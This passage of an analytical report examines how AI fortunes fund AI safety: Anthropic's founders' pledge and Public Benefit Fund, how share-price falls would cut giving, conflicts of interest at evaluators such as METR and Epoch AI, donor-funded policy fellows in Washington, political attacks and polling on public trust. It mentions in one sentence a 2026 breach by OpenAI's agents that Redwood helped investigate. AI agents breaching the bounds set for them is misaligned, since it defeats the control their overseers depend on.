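The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at the last private share price. The pledge's estimated value rose by more than $30 billion in under a month, although the founders had not promised anything more.

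The Public Benefit Fund is a firmer commitment, because Anthropic has already transferred the shares. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a company. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) explains that a charitable foundation would have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year and publish its tax returns. The fund has neither duty, although Anthropic says it will report on the fund's activities. The board may add another 2% of Anthropic to the fund each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline.

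Independent safety researchers may get little money from that fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its work on AI safety and interpretability would mostly continue inside the company, and that it named the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use of the fund. Researchers are more likely to get money from Anthropic's founders and employees. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, and about half the staff already take part in the company's donation scheme.

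### What a fall in AI shares would do

Nan Ransohoff forecast $37 billion a year in new giving, assuming that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff would pay out 10% of their $370 billion in philanthropic assets. The table shows how annual giving changes with share prices and payout rates.

| Value of the assets | Given each year at 10% | Given each year at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $740 billion (doubled) | $74 billion | $37 billion |
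| $370 billion (the estimate) | $37 billion | $18.5 billion |
| $185 billion (halved) | $18.5 billion | $9.3 billion |
| $74 billion (down 80%) | $7.4 billion | $3.7 billion |

The 5% column may be the more realistic one. Good Ventures paid out about 4.8% of its assets in the year to June 2024, and 8.6% in the year to June 2022, when it was giving more than usual. Ransohoff has also described a more optimistic case, in which valuations double, donors pay out faster and annual giving approaches $100 billion.

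Shares in a large technology company can fall by nearly 80%, as Meta's did in 2021 and 2022 before recovering. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $87.64 two sessions later, a drop of 21%. Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the combined value of the founders' pledge and the Public Benefit Fund by about $2.2 billion, roughly twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026.

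An 80% fall would reduce the $37 billion a year to $7.4 billion, which is still nearly four times what Coefficient Giving expects to give to all causes this year. So a crash need not leave AI safety poorer than it is today, but it would hurt organisations that had already expanded. If they had been receiving 5% of the $37 billion, or $1.85 billion a year, and had hired accordingly, the same share would bring in $370 million after the crash. They would have to dismiss most of the people they had hired, or find another donor when many technology fortunes had shrunk together.

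Foundations often soften such shocks by basing each year's giving on their average assets over several years, but this helps less when the loss is large and lasting. A three-year average would set the first year's giving after the crash at about $27 billion, more than a third of the $74 billion left. Selling shares early and buying a mix of other assets is safer. Anthropic's founders and staff cannot do this yet because of the limits on sales, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake is also linked to its control of OpenAI.

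The Next Web concludes that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger. Whether that is right depends on why the shares fall. If investors lose faith because AI has stopped improving, the danger may shrink along with the funding. If shares fall because a model causes a disaster, or because competition destroys profits while the technology keeps advancing, researchers would lose their funding when they most needed it.

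Some organisations deliberately tie their finances to AI shares. Epoch AI's *Funders* explains that the group, which tests models, invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks because it expects them to gain in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is sensible insurance against rapid progress, but it also gives an organisation that publishes influential measurements of AI a small financial interest in AI companies doing well.

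### Who pays the evaluators

The same fortunes support the outside organisations that check AI companies' work. Redwood helped to investigate the 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents. Its $36.6 million grant came from Coefficient Giving, whose main patrons had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. If this tie had any influence, it could as easily have made Redwood too harsh on OpenAI as too gentle, which is the effect critics usually worry such ties will have.

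Epoch AI depends still more heavily on one grantmaker. Of the donations above $70,000 for which Epoch AI lists an amount, about $47.8 million has come from Coefficient Giving since 2022 and about $2.2 million from everyone else, so Coefficient Giving's share is roughly 96%. Nearly half of Coefficient Giving's money arrived in October 2026 as a single payment of $22.7 million, apparently the first third of a three-year grant. Epoch AI also earns fees from clients that have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It says it looks for full editorial independence in the work it publishes.

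METR has a broader set of supporters. Its funding statement lists the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, along with the Pew and Packard charities, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute, Longview's pooled funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and several individuals. METR also earns a small income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, but it makes heavy use of free access to their models.

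METR has tightened its rules on donors. Its founder once wrote, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI laboratories if the employees were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a leading AI company. This rule will cost METR a lot of money if Anthropic's staff become some of the field's largest donors.

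It may also become hard to apply. An Anthropic employee could give to a pooled fund without naming a recipient, and the fund's managers could then choose METR. The employee would not have directed the gift, but part of METR's funding would still come from Anthropic shares. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, raises the broader problem that a company's workforce could become the main source of money for the organisations meant to oversee it.

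### The case against METR's independence

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a month later that a METR team had started and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially.

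Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He objected first to personal ties. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argued that an auditor with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw.

Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former head, has the best documented of these ties. *Holden Karnofsky*, an older page on METR's website, lists him as an unpaid adviser to METR at a time when he still worked for Open Philanthropy, and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He has since joined Anthropic.

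The financial part of the charge is weaker. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme funded by Coefficient Giving at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits he cannot prove it. Unless there was such an understanding, RAND made its own choice, and in either case METR has enough other supporters that it would probably have survived without this grant.

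Gyges has a stronger argument about free model access, because access is the main thing AI companies sell and METR would otherwise have to buy it. He also points out that METR has only about 35 employees. Anthropic has about 5,300, so even a completely independent METR could watch only a small part of what the company does.

Joe Bak-Coleman makes a broader complaint in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), which maps the ties among AI companies, billionaires, their charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that promotes independent testing. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He says his point is about this structure, not anybody's intentions. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and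 a charity named "Carboniferous Giving" paid the inspectors.

That comparison is partly fair, since reviews of drug trials have found that company-funded trials reach favourable conclusions more often than others. But a drug company usually pays for its trials directly, whereas METR takes no cash from the companies it evaluates. METR's own policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, offers a better test. It requires staff to write down every possible conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable, unaffiliated person who read that account would trust the assessment materially less. The friendships and the history with Karnofsky would probably lower such a person's trust, though the RAND grant alone probably would not.

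Recent moves between employers matter too, but the evaluators' written rules don't fully cover them. Under the forum's standard, evaluators state whether anyone working on an evaluation is currently employed by the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that this misses people who have just left a company or hope to join one. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's assessment of the company before its flotation, and METR could still truthfully answer "No". METR disclosed the talks, although the standard did not require it to. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

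### Moskovitz's shares

Bak-Coleman also complains that the forum's standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The most important stake, in Anthropic, belonged to Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz also attended the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes The New York Times, which expected the investment to be worth billions at Anthropic's IPO. A spokesperson told the newspaper that the couple had moved the stake into a non-profit in 2025 so they would not profit personally, but did not name the non-profit.

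Public tax records do not yet show where the shares went. The latest Good Ventures return that ProPublica summarises covers the period up to June 2024, before the transfer, and the summary does not list any Anthropic shares. If the recipient is a private foundation, a later return should list the shares. Other kinds of non-profit disclose less about their investments.

If the spokesperson's account is accurate, the transfer answers the crudest version of the charge, because Moskovitz can no longer grow richer from a flattering report on Anthropic. But the non-profit will still have more to give if Anthropic prospers, and some of its gifts may go to AI safety. Evaluators who hope for those gifts would then have a reason, though a distant one, to want Anthropic's share price to rise. The couple could easily reduce the problem by naming the non-profit and publishing a timetable for selling its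 Anthropic shares.

### Berger's defence

Berger defends Coefficient Giving's role mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. He argues that donors can move faster than government, and he told Smith that "you don't necessarily want [AI companies] regulating themselves". He sees donors as paying for a public good until regulators are ready. He insists that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and he told an audience in July that he did not expect his organisation to play an overwhelmingly dominant role as new donors arrive.

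The argument from speed is convincing. When OpenAI needed outside investigators in a hurry, it found them at two donor-funded organisations that already had the necessary skills. Berger's case is less convincing on the conflict of interest. It explains why private donors should pay for evaluators but not why they should own shares in the companies being evaluated, and a donor with no AI holdings could act just as quickly.

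Coefficient Giving has conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, which date from its years as Open Philanthropy. Employees who investigate grants must list their conflicts at least once a year. The legal team can then require them to disclose a conflict to the people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or withdraw, according to Open Philanthropy. These rules suit a grant officer whose friend applies for money, since a colleague can take over the grant. They cannot do much about a patron's investments, because nobody can stand in for the patron.

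### When grantees attack the companies

Donors' investments in Anthropic have not stopped all the organisations they fund from criticising it. On 18 November 2026, the day Anthropic set its share price, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning the world about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organisers also objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to pause. By the centre's count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories included Max Tegmark and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

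The centre had taken a good deal of money from Anthropic's early investors. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which draws on tax data, lists general grants of $5.16 million and $4.03 million to the centre from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Tallinn, another early investor, has supported it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These gifts did not stop the centre from publicly attacking Anthropic at a very bad time for its share price.

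The statement is weaker evidence about organisations that still need the money. Good Ventures' available tax returns end in June 2024, so they do not show whether the couple were still supporting the centre when it published. If that support had ended, the centre had less to lose. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, had also been criticising Anthropic's research priorities since at least 2025, and he has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI, owned by Elon Musk.

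Other cases support the same conclusion, though. Tallinn funded AI Lab Watch, and Moskovitz himself wrote in several posts that Anthropic and the rest of the industry were advancing too quickly for society to control. An investor who wanted to protect his share price would have kept quiet, at least until after the IPO.

These cases make it unlikely that the patrons punish criticism of Anthropic as a matter of policy. They are weaker evidence about evaluators, because a campaign group can condemn a company without having access to it. METR needs Anthropic's permission to see unreleased models and internal records, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Bak-Coleman notes that the forum's standard does not address this pressure, which would remain even if METR replaced all its donors.

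Anthropic, which pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, acknowledged part of the problem when it announced the arrangement, saying that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). With pooled funding, AI companies could all pay into one fund and an outside body could choose who inspects whom, so no evaluator would depend for income on the company it was judging. Evaluators would still need a legal right of entry, which neither a patron nor a pool of companies can give them.

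## Funding in Washington, political attacks and public trust

Only governments can give evaluators a legal right to enter AI companies. Some of the field's patrons have paid for people who advise the American government on AI, and Politico published a long investigation of this funding in October 2023. Since then, a Republican senator, OpenAI's lawyers and President Trump's officials have questioned whose interests AI safety groups serve.

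### How donor money reached policymakers

Congress has few staff who know much about AI. An office that wants AI expertise can take on a fellow, a temporary staff member paid by an outside organisation. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay fellows in Congress and federal agencies, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also supports congressional fellows.

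In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new non-profit. Horizon's founders ran the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up a legal entity. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. By about autumn 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others at the White House and the departments of Defense and Commerce.

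The fellows explain technical questions to lawmakers and may help draft bills, under the direction of their host offices. Many later get permanent government jobs, so a short donor-paid fellowship can have a lasting effect.

Grants to think tanks work less directly. Analysts write reports, testify at hearings and brief officials, and some become officials themselves. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch CSET, Georgetown's centre on technology and security, and another $42 million in 2021. In April 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI, and a month later another $10 million for biosecurity. It also made several grants to the Center for a New American Security, including one in 2020 for the work of the researcher Paul Scharre.

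Jason Matheny's career connects several of these institutions. He founded CSET, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and then became RAND's chief executive, where he could decide how to spend both of Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants. In September 2023 he also joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small body that helps govern the company.

### Politico's investigation

Brendan Bordelon (2023) connected these grants and careers in a Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He found that Open Philanthropy's money was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop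 advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Bordelon also listed the network's ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on its board. In 2016 OpenAI's Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company.

The article described an April 2023 email in which Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist with ties to effective altruism, sent a detailed licensing proposal to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder had set up. Alstott wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He said it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND told Bordelon that Alstott wanted privacy because the proposal was unfinished.

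Bordelon and the critics he interviewed concluded from this evidence that the network could draw Congress's attention away from present harms and that the network's proposals could help the leading AI companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would turn its attention to AI only once and waste that chance on science fiction. He compared the network to one that another patron, Eric Schmidt, had recently built in Washington.

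Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, which would strengthen their monopolies. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups with less dangerous systems. Either could be right, depending on where Congress set the threshold. A high threshold would leave small companies alone until they tried to compete at the frontier, and would then burden them more than established rivals. Anthropic was not pushing for the plan, and its co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners".

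Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the fellowships themselves. He thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and he called the fellowships a way for the AI industry to insert its staff into Congress. Calling them that went too far, because the funder was a foundation with investments and friends in the industry, not the industry itself. His rule is reasonable, but it would also exclude many fellows funded by scientific societies, which have policy interests too.

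Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme did not pursue any particular policy, select for belief in long-term AI risks or send fellows to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 partly contradicts him. It said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but would not require applicants to hold any particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

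The host offices gave Bordelon a more mundane account, saying that Senator Todd Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and that the Senate Commerce Committee's had worked largely on a law that subsidises semiconductor production. Photographs showed at least two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI, but Bordelon did not identify any bill provision that a fellow had written to suit a donor. He presents strong evidence that the network had access to lawmakers, but much less evidence of what it did with that access.

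Other journalists repeated the story in stronger terms. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", although much of Bordelon's information about the fellows had come from Horizon's own website.

### Evidence of influence on policy

Some of the clearest evidence that donor-backed analysts affected policy comes from their own statements. At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny said RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that he expected from the White House the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. Matheny had an incentive to impress his staff, but he was well placed to know whether the analyses had influenced policy.

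The export controls limit sales of advanced chips to China. Many AI safety donors and researchers favour them because they may slow the spread of dangerous systems. National security hawks favour them too, since they may hold back China's military. A Horizon fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee did work that supported the controls, and another studied them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority in buying the best chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. Banks is a China hawk and could easily have wanted such a bill anyway, and some Horizon fellows are sceptical of export controls.

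In December 2023, two months after Politico's article, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up an American AI safety institute. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that the agency planned a research partnership with RAND. The lawmakers complained that the agency had not announced a competitive process for its grants, and that outside groups working on AI safety routinely "hide behind secrecy". Their complaint is stronger than most because it concerned public money and an open competition could settle it.

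### From a senator's letter to the White House

The attacks became more partisan after that. In late 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had begun inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Cruz argued in the committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) that the centre should have registered under the law on foreign agents. He noted that it is in Britain, that most of its directors are foreign, and that it had lobbied in Washington and hosted a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI safety institute.

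Cruz also accused the centre of promoting "left-wing social policy" because it counted unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. A year earlier, critics quoted in Politico had accused the same circle of caring too little about AI's effects on ordinary people.

In 2025, as part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes how a man with legal papers came one August evening to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a watchdog on AI companies.

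A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. According to Calvin, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #15*, the company demanded his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency at large AI companies that Encode had worked on. Calvin said that Elon Musk had nothing to do with Encode and that OpenAI was using its lawsuit with Musk to intimidate its critics.

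OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case, so the company could fairly look for conflicts of interest and links to competitors, The Decoder reported. He said that service by a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Ann O'Leary, one of the company's lawyers, said the critics kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them", according to a separate Decoder report.

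OpenAI could legitimately ask any group that intervened in Musk's case about its ties to him. It is much less clear why OpenAI needed Calvin's correspondence about a state bill, since a list of donors and any messages with Musk would have answered the question. A one-person charity cannot easily afford a lawyer to dispute such a request. The 2026 trial was decided on how late Musk had sued, so it did not test OpenAI's suspicion about his allies.

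In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of spending $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. Sacks is a venture capitalist and was an early executive at PayPal, where Peter Thiel and Musk both served as chief executive. The $1 billion figure was Nirit Weiss-Blatt's 2025 estimate of how much donors had given to work on existential risk, and much of that money had paid for technical research. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Eva Roytburg, 2025) reports Sacks's main evidence: 83% of people in China think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, but only 39% in the United States do. Sacks attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

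The percentages match those in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which also contains good evidence against his explanation. In the same polling, Canada stood at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%, and neither country has been a main target of American donors. The American figure had risen four points since 2022, while donors greatly increased their spending on AI safety. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its large benefits.

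Sacks continued this argument in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported his warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. The wider administration took it up in September, after Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others had called for slower development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax" and that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The administration says it worries that safety rules would let China overtake the United States.

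Sympathetic outlets supplied names and connections. On Fox News' website, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) described Moskovitz as a Democratic megadonor and relayed critics' claim of a coordinated campaign. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar charge about Anthropic's supporters. In the Stanford Review, a student newspaper that Thiel co-founded, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" by donors, political committees, researchers and industry leaders to win support for a government-imposed slowdown.

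People who want the same law usually plan together, so the Stanford Review's charge would be serious only if they had pretended not to know each other. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that Weiss-Blatt's map shows that hundreds of separate organisations use similar language, but not that anyone coordinates them.

Two other requests for investigations in 2026 could be mistaken for part of this campaign. In July, six House members asked the Justice Department to look into foreign-linked groups that oppose American AI infrastructure. Their letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026) focuses on China and the left-wing network of businessman Neville Roy Singham, and does not mention effective altruism or Coefficient Giving. In September, two House Republicans urged the tax authorities to examine China-linked money behind protests against data centres, according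 to *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026).

Congress is likely to scrutinise the companies next. Democrats won both chambers in November and will be able to issue subpoenas when they take control on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that lawmakers have promised. Its headings include AI companies, Nvidia, data centres, Musk's businesses and the White House's ties to industry, but none is devoted to the charities that fund AI safety.

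### Political money on both sides

The AI industry's investors have built a political operation of their own. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it opposes candidates who favour strict state rules on AI. By spring 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed a total of $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The difference may be pledges, or money held by affiliated groups that do not have to report it.

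Anthropic backed the other side. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards.

| Money | Sum | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to CSET, 2019 and 2021 | $97 million | Bordelon |
| Open Philanthropy to RAND, April and May 2023 | $15.5 million | Bordelon |
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures to Horizon, 2022 and 2023 | $14.7 million | Washington Examiner |
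| Donors to Leading the Future, to spring 2026 | Over $75 million reported, $140 million claimed | Transformer |
| Anthropic to Public First Action, February 2026 | $20 million | Anthropic's announcement |

The grants to CSET, RAND and Horizon total about $127 million over several years. That figure excludes other think tanks, but it includes a good deal of work on biosecurity and foreign technology that has little to do with AI safety. Leading the Future, a super PAC, says it raised more than that in its first year. Super PACs exist to support candidates, which American charities may not do. An advertising campaign can also frighten a legislator within weeks, whereas a fellow or a report may influence dozens of decisions over a decade.

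The industry's spending makes it hard to accept Sacks's account of one rich network manipulating an otherwise open debate, though it does not excuse any fault in the donors' methods.

### Whether the money is hidden, and what it buys

Critics of the donors often conflate the claims that the funding is hidden, that it buys conclusions, and that those conclusions are therefore false.

There is some evidence of concealment, though most of it concerns missing details. Open Philanthropy published its large grants, and Horizon named its fellows and their host offices. But a senator's constituent who met a Horizon fellow would have had to trace the fellow's salary through an intermediary to learn that the money came from Moskovitz. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide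 the connection. He asked Bordelon to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through another foundation. Horizon has also received millions of dollars through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, whose donor-advised funds make the original donor hard to identify. Congressional offices could fix most of these gaps by listing every fellow's ultimate funders beside the fellow's name.

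The claim that funding changes analysts' conclusions has weaker support. RAND said that its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings, and CSET said that it has complete discretion over its research, but any think tank would say the same. A donor can also favor a conclusion without dictating it, by choosing which analyst to fund. Open Philanthropy paid for Scharre's work in 2020, and he later advocated licensing, but it may well have chosen him because he already took the danger seriously. The grants probably increased the number of people making such arguments in Washington without changing many of their minds. Showing a larger effect on their views would require comparing the recommendations of similar analysts with and without grants, which neither Bordelon nor Sacks did.

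The funding cannot show that the warnings are false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger from AI is real, and an independent analyst would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not. Her warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 43%.

The reader then learns that a donor hired her because she was already worried, so she would have given the warning 95% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not. Her warning should now raise the reader's estimate only from 20% to about 23%. Learning about the donor removes most of the increase from her warning, but it is no reason to go below 20%, which would require evidence about AI itself.

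People who accept the warnings should make the same discount and look for evidence from people the donors did not choose. Agreement from wealthy people is a weak argument for a risk, though, as Adelstein told Roytburg, it is no argument against one.

### What the public believes

There is little sign that Americans became less worried about AI, as they should have if attacks on the patrons had discredited their message. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asks American adults how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. The jump came between surveys on either side of ChatGPT's first months, and Pew had finished its 2023 survey before Politico's investigation appeared. Concern then stayed roughly level while criticism of the donors grew.

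Many Americans also worry about the extreme risks. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. She thinks hostility to AI has grown since the administration began its campaign against effective altruism. One poll cannot establish that, and concern might have risen even more without the campaign. But the campaign has not persuaded most Americans that the danger is a hoax.

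In a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic, reported by Transformer, existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group, behind issues such as job losses and cyberattacks. This qualifies the 63%, because someone can think that AI might destroy humanity and still worry more about their income. The ranking also fits poorly with Sacks's account, since a billion-dollar campaign about extinction should have made it people's main worry about AI.

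Most people may not know who the patrons are. Akshyae Singh, who trains online creators to talk about AI safety, told Transformer that the usual response outside Washington and Silicon Valley is "Who are you guys?" If the attacks have had so little effect mainly because few people have heard of Moskovitz, they could become more effective as he becomes better known.

People who do know the donors are more suspicious. A former Biden official, quoted in Politico and later in Transformer, said that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as just to the right of the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Some AI safety researchers understand the suspicion. Daniel Filan of METR said that if people terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might suspect that something had gone wrong.

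Polls cannot isolate the effect of a funder or a spokesman. To measure it, an experimenter would have to give people the same warning about AI and vary only the name attached to it, such as Musk's, Geoffrey Hinton's or nobody's, then repeat the test with the funder's name. Experiments on other sciences give some idea of the likely results.

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 doctors replied. The summaries varied in the quality of the trial and in whether they named a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health, or no funder. When a summary named a company instead of no funder, the odds that doctors would express more confidence in the results were 29% lower, and the odds that they would be more willing to prescribe the drug were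 32% lower. The odds for prescribing were about half as high for a company-funded trial as for a government-funded one.

The doctors discounted good trials as well as bad ones. That should worry donor-funded AI safety researchers, because better methods may not fully protect their work from suspicion. The comparison is imperfect because a drug company gains when doctors believe its trial, whereas a patron who owns shares in an AI company could gain or lose from a frightening report about AI.

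Political associations can do similar damage. Zhang (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023) surveyed 4,260 Americans and told some of them that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted the journal much less, and fewer of them asked to see its articles on vaccines. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. Republicans who hear that a Democratic megadonor pays for AI safety research may react the same way.

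When Musk warned about AI in 2014, he was a celebrated engineer with no strong party identity. He has since spent heavily to elect Trump and now runs an AI company, so the same warnings might reassure some Republicans, put off many Democrats and look to both like an attack on his competitors.

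## Patrons of early genetics

Private donors paid for much of the early research in genetics, decades before governments did so on any scale. Their money built both laboratories where future Nobel laureates worked and an office that campaigned to sterilise people it considered unfit. García Deister (2011), in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*, notes that private foundations were the main funders of biological research in the United States and allied countries from 1907 to 1945. Historians have had time to judge what those patrons achieved, but it is too early to judge the patrons of AI safety in the same way.

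### Carnegie's station and Harriman's office

The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie founded the Carnegie Institution of Washington in 1902 with $10 million for scientific research. Charles Davenport, a biologist who ran a summer laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor on Long Island, began asking the institution for money almost at once. He was one of the first Americans to write about Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance, which botanists had rediscovered in 1900. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, he also met the English eugenicists Galton and Pearson on a trip to Europe in 1902. After two years of letters, the institution agreed to open a Station for Experimental Evolution at Cold Spring Harbor, and SNAC's *Davenport, Charles Benedict, 1866-1944* dates his appointment as director to 19 January 1904.

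Carnegie liked to back individual geniuses, and his favourite was the Californian plant breeder Luther Burbank, but an expert corrected his judgment within a few years. The Carnegie Institution sent George Shull, a botanist at Cold Spring Harbor, to learn Burbank's methods. Shull concluded that they were not scientific, according to the *Centennial History of the Carnegie Institution*. The trustees already had doubts, and the institution stopped Burbank's grant in 1909. The institution also paid for Shull's own experiments with maize, which helped create modern hybrid corn.

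The correction took much longer at the Eugenics Record Office, which opened next to the station in 1910. Davenport had persuaded Mary Harriman, a railway owner's widow who was interested in human heredity, to pay for it. Time's *Science* put her husband's estate at $100 million. DNALC's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (2)*, drawn from the office's own records, credits her with working out its policy as well as supporting it. In 1918 she gave the office to the Carnegie Institution with an endowment of $500,000.

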